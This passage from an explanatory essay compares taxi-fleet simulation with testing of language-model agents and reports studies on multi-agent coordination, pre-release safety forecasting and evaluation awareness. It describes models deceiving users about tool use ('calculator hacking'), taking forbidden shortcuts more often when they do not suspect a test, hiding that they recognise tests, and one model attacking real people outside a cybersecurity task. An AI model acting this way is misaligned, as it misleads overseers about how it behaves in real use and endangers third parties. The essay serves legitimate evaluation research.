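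The businesses in Bansal and colleagues' simulation do not learn, so none of them starts replying faster or lowers its quality. The researchers say that their market is static and that agents who adapt to past results would be a natural extension. They found a bias in the agents, but its effect on a market is still a guess. No real customer spent money, and stronger models have replaced most of the ones they tested.

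### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Whether to use central dispatch is also a question when many people's agents share a limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. It covers 77 scenarios, run with up to five recent models and normally 20 times per scenario and arrangement. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers need code fixes merged before a deadline. The remaining settings are a fully booked clinic with urgent patients and a group of people ordering food or booking a trip together.

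The table gives average scores for two Claude models when the agents could message one another. The scores are shares of the best achievable result, except in the clinic, where they count urgent patients who were seen on time and whose displaced patient got a new appointment.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
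| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code merges | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code merges | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, the single agent honored one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did. The budget problem was worse in larger teams. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. A tester who tried only the smallest team would have missed most of this problem.

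Letting agents message one another did not reliably solve the problem. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams that could not message one another did better than those that could (81.0% versus 69.5%). In the group bookings, agents almost always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but in only 47% to 67% of cases had the message reached that agent's working text by the time it paid.

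Paliskara and colleagues then tried instructing the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, which raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent. For the group bookings, they blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of failed Opus 5 runs then succeeded on a second try. Rerunning the failures without the block succeeded 45.5% of the time, so the block itself accounted for less than 28 percentage points.

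Each setting needed its own fix, and the researchers designed the fixes after studying failures in the same scenarios, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The single agent also saw everyone's requests, an advantage that real systems often lack. Agents that belong to customers of rival companies are more like Waymo's and Uber's cars, which no common dispatcher controls. All of these results come from simulation. Language models helped write every scenario, and no real patients or programmers took part, so none could complain, switch agents or ask for something else.

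### A forecast that OpenAI checked after release

The best recent example of recording predictions in advance tested single models, not groups of agents. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at what happened after release, although they had updated the method in the meantime.

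Across several releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts. Its estimates of the size of the change were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer to the real rate than a guess of no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

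Testing a new chatbot on old conversations is like testing a new taxi dispatcher on old trips. If a new model can do more, people will ask it for things that do not appear in last month's messages. Williams and colleagues checked how much this mattered and found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from the model before it, and they warn against treating the result as evidence for larger jumps in what a model can do.

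Publishing the inaccurate forecasts was as useful as the method. Because OpenAI had both a forecast and a measured outcome, its researchers could trace the calculator error to a cause that engineers can fix, which nobody could do for the taxi simulations.

### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike a simulated taxi, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the text of a test often reveals that it is a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test and 5.38% of the real conversations. Exam-style questions and standard file names were enough for it to recognize a test. Replayed real conversations were much harder for it to distinguish from real use.

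Models may also recognize that they are being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An overseer who read only the model's comments would have concluded that it was recognizing tests less often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers track AI systems are weakening.

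It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 but did not report how far it changed the model's behavior. A small experiment in another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the previous model's rate, from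 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If these rates held for agents in a team, the gap between testing and real use would grow with the size of the team. Suppose five agents work on a shared project, each decides independently whether to take a shortcut, and one shortcut spoils the project. If each agent takes a shortcut 7% of the time in testing, the project stays clean in 70% of tests. If each does so 34% of the time in real use, the project stays clean only 13% of the time. A tester could then approve a system that fails in most real uses.

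The bias can also run the other way, because a model may behave badly if it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). AISI saw a dangerous version of this in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during a cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to take bad behavior in a simulation seriously even if the model says it thought nothing was real.

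Testers can run each scenario with and without an explicit sign that it is a test and publish the difference in results. They can also build scenarios from real records, as OpenAI did. Neither method rules out that a model detects the test without revealing this in its output, so comparing simulation results with those from a staged release is more important for AI agents than it was for cars.

### What simulation does well

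Simulation remains the cheapest way to find out that a plan is bad. Levin and colleagues simulated a fleet of 60,000 cars in Austin, and no city would buy that many cars just to run the same test.

Simulation is also safer, because trying an untested coding agent on a company's live systems could cause the leak or deletion that the trial was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model, with access to a copy of the code and to past replies, imitate those systems' replies. When another model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

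Simulation is most convincing when it rules a design out. The Lisbon model favored the solo fleet by assuming a single operator, cars that followed its instructions, and travelers who gave up driving, yet total driving still rose. Real companies and riders would almost certainly have done worse. The same reasoning applies to Paliskara and colleagues' teams of agents that could not message one another. With Opus 5, those teams reached 7% of the best result on the computing budget. A negative result is weaker when the model leaves out something that would have helped the design, as the Lisbon transition cases did with buses.

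Simulating language-model agents costs more than simulating taxis did. According to Paliskara and colleagues, testing every arrangement once in the 74 scenarios they are releasing takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another, and uses about 5.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Varying the number of users, their willingness to take part and the mix of companies multiplies the time and tokens needed, and most researchers cannot afford that. They will be tempted to test one favorable case, as the taxi modelers did.
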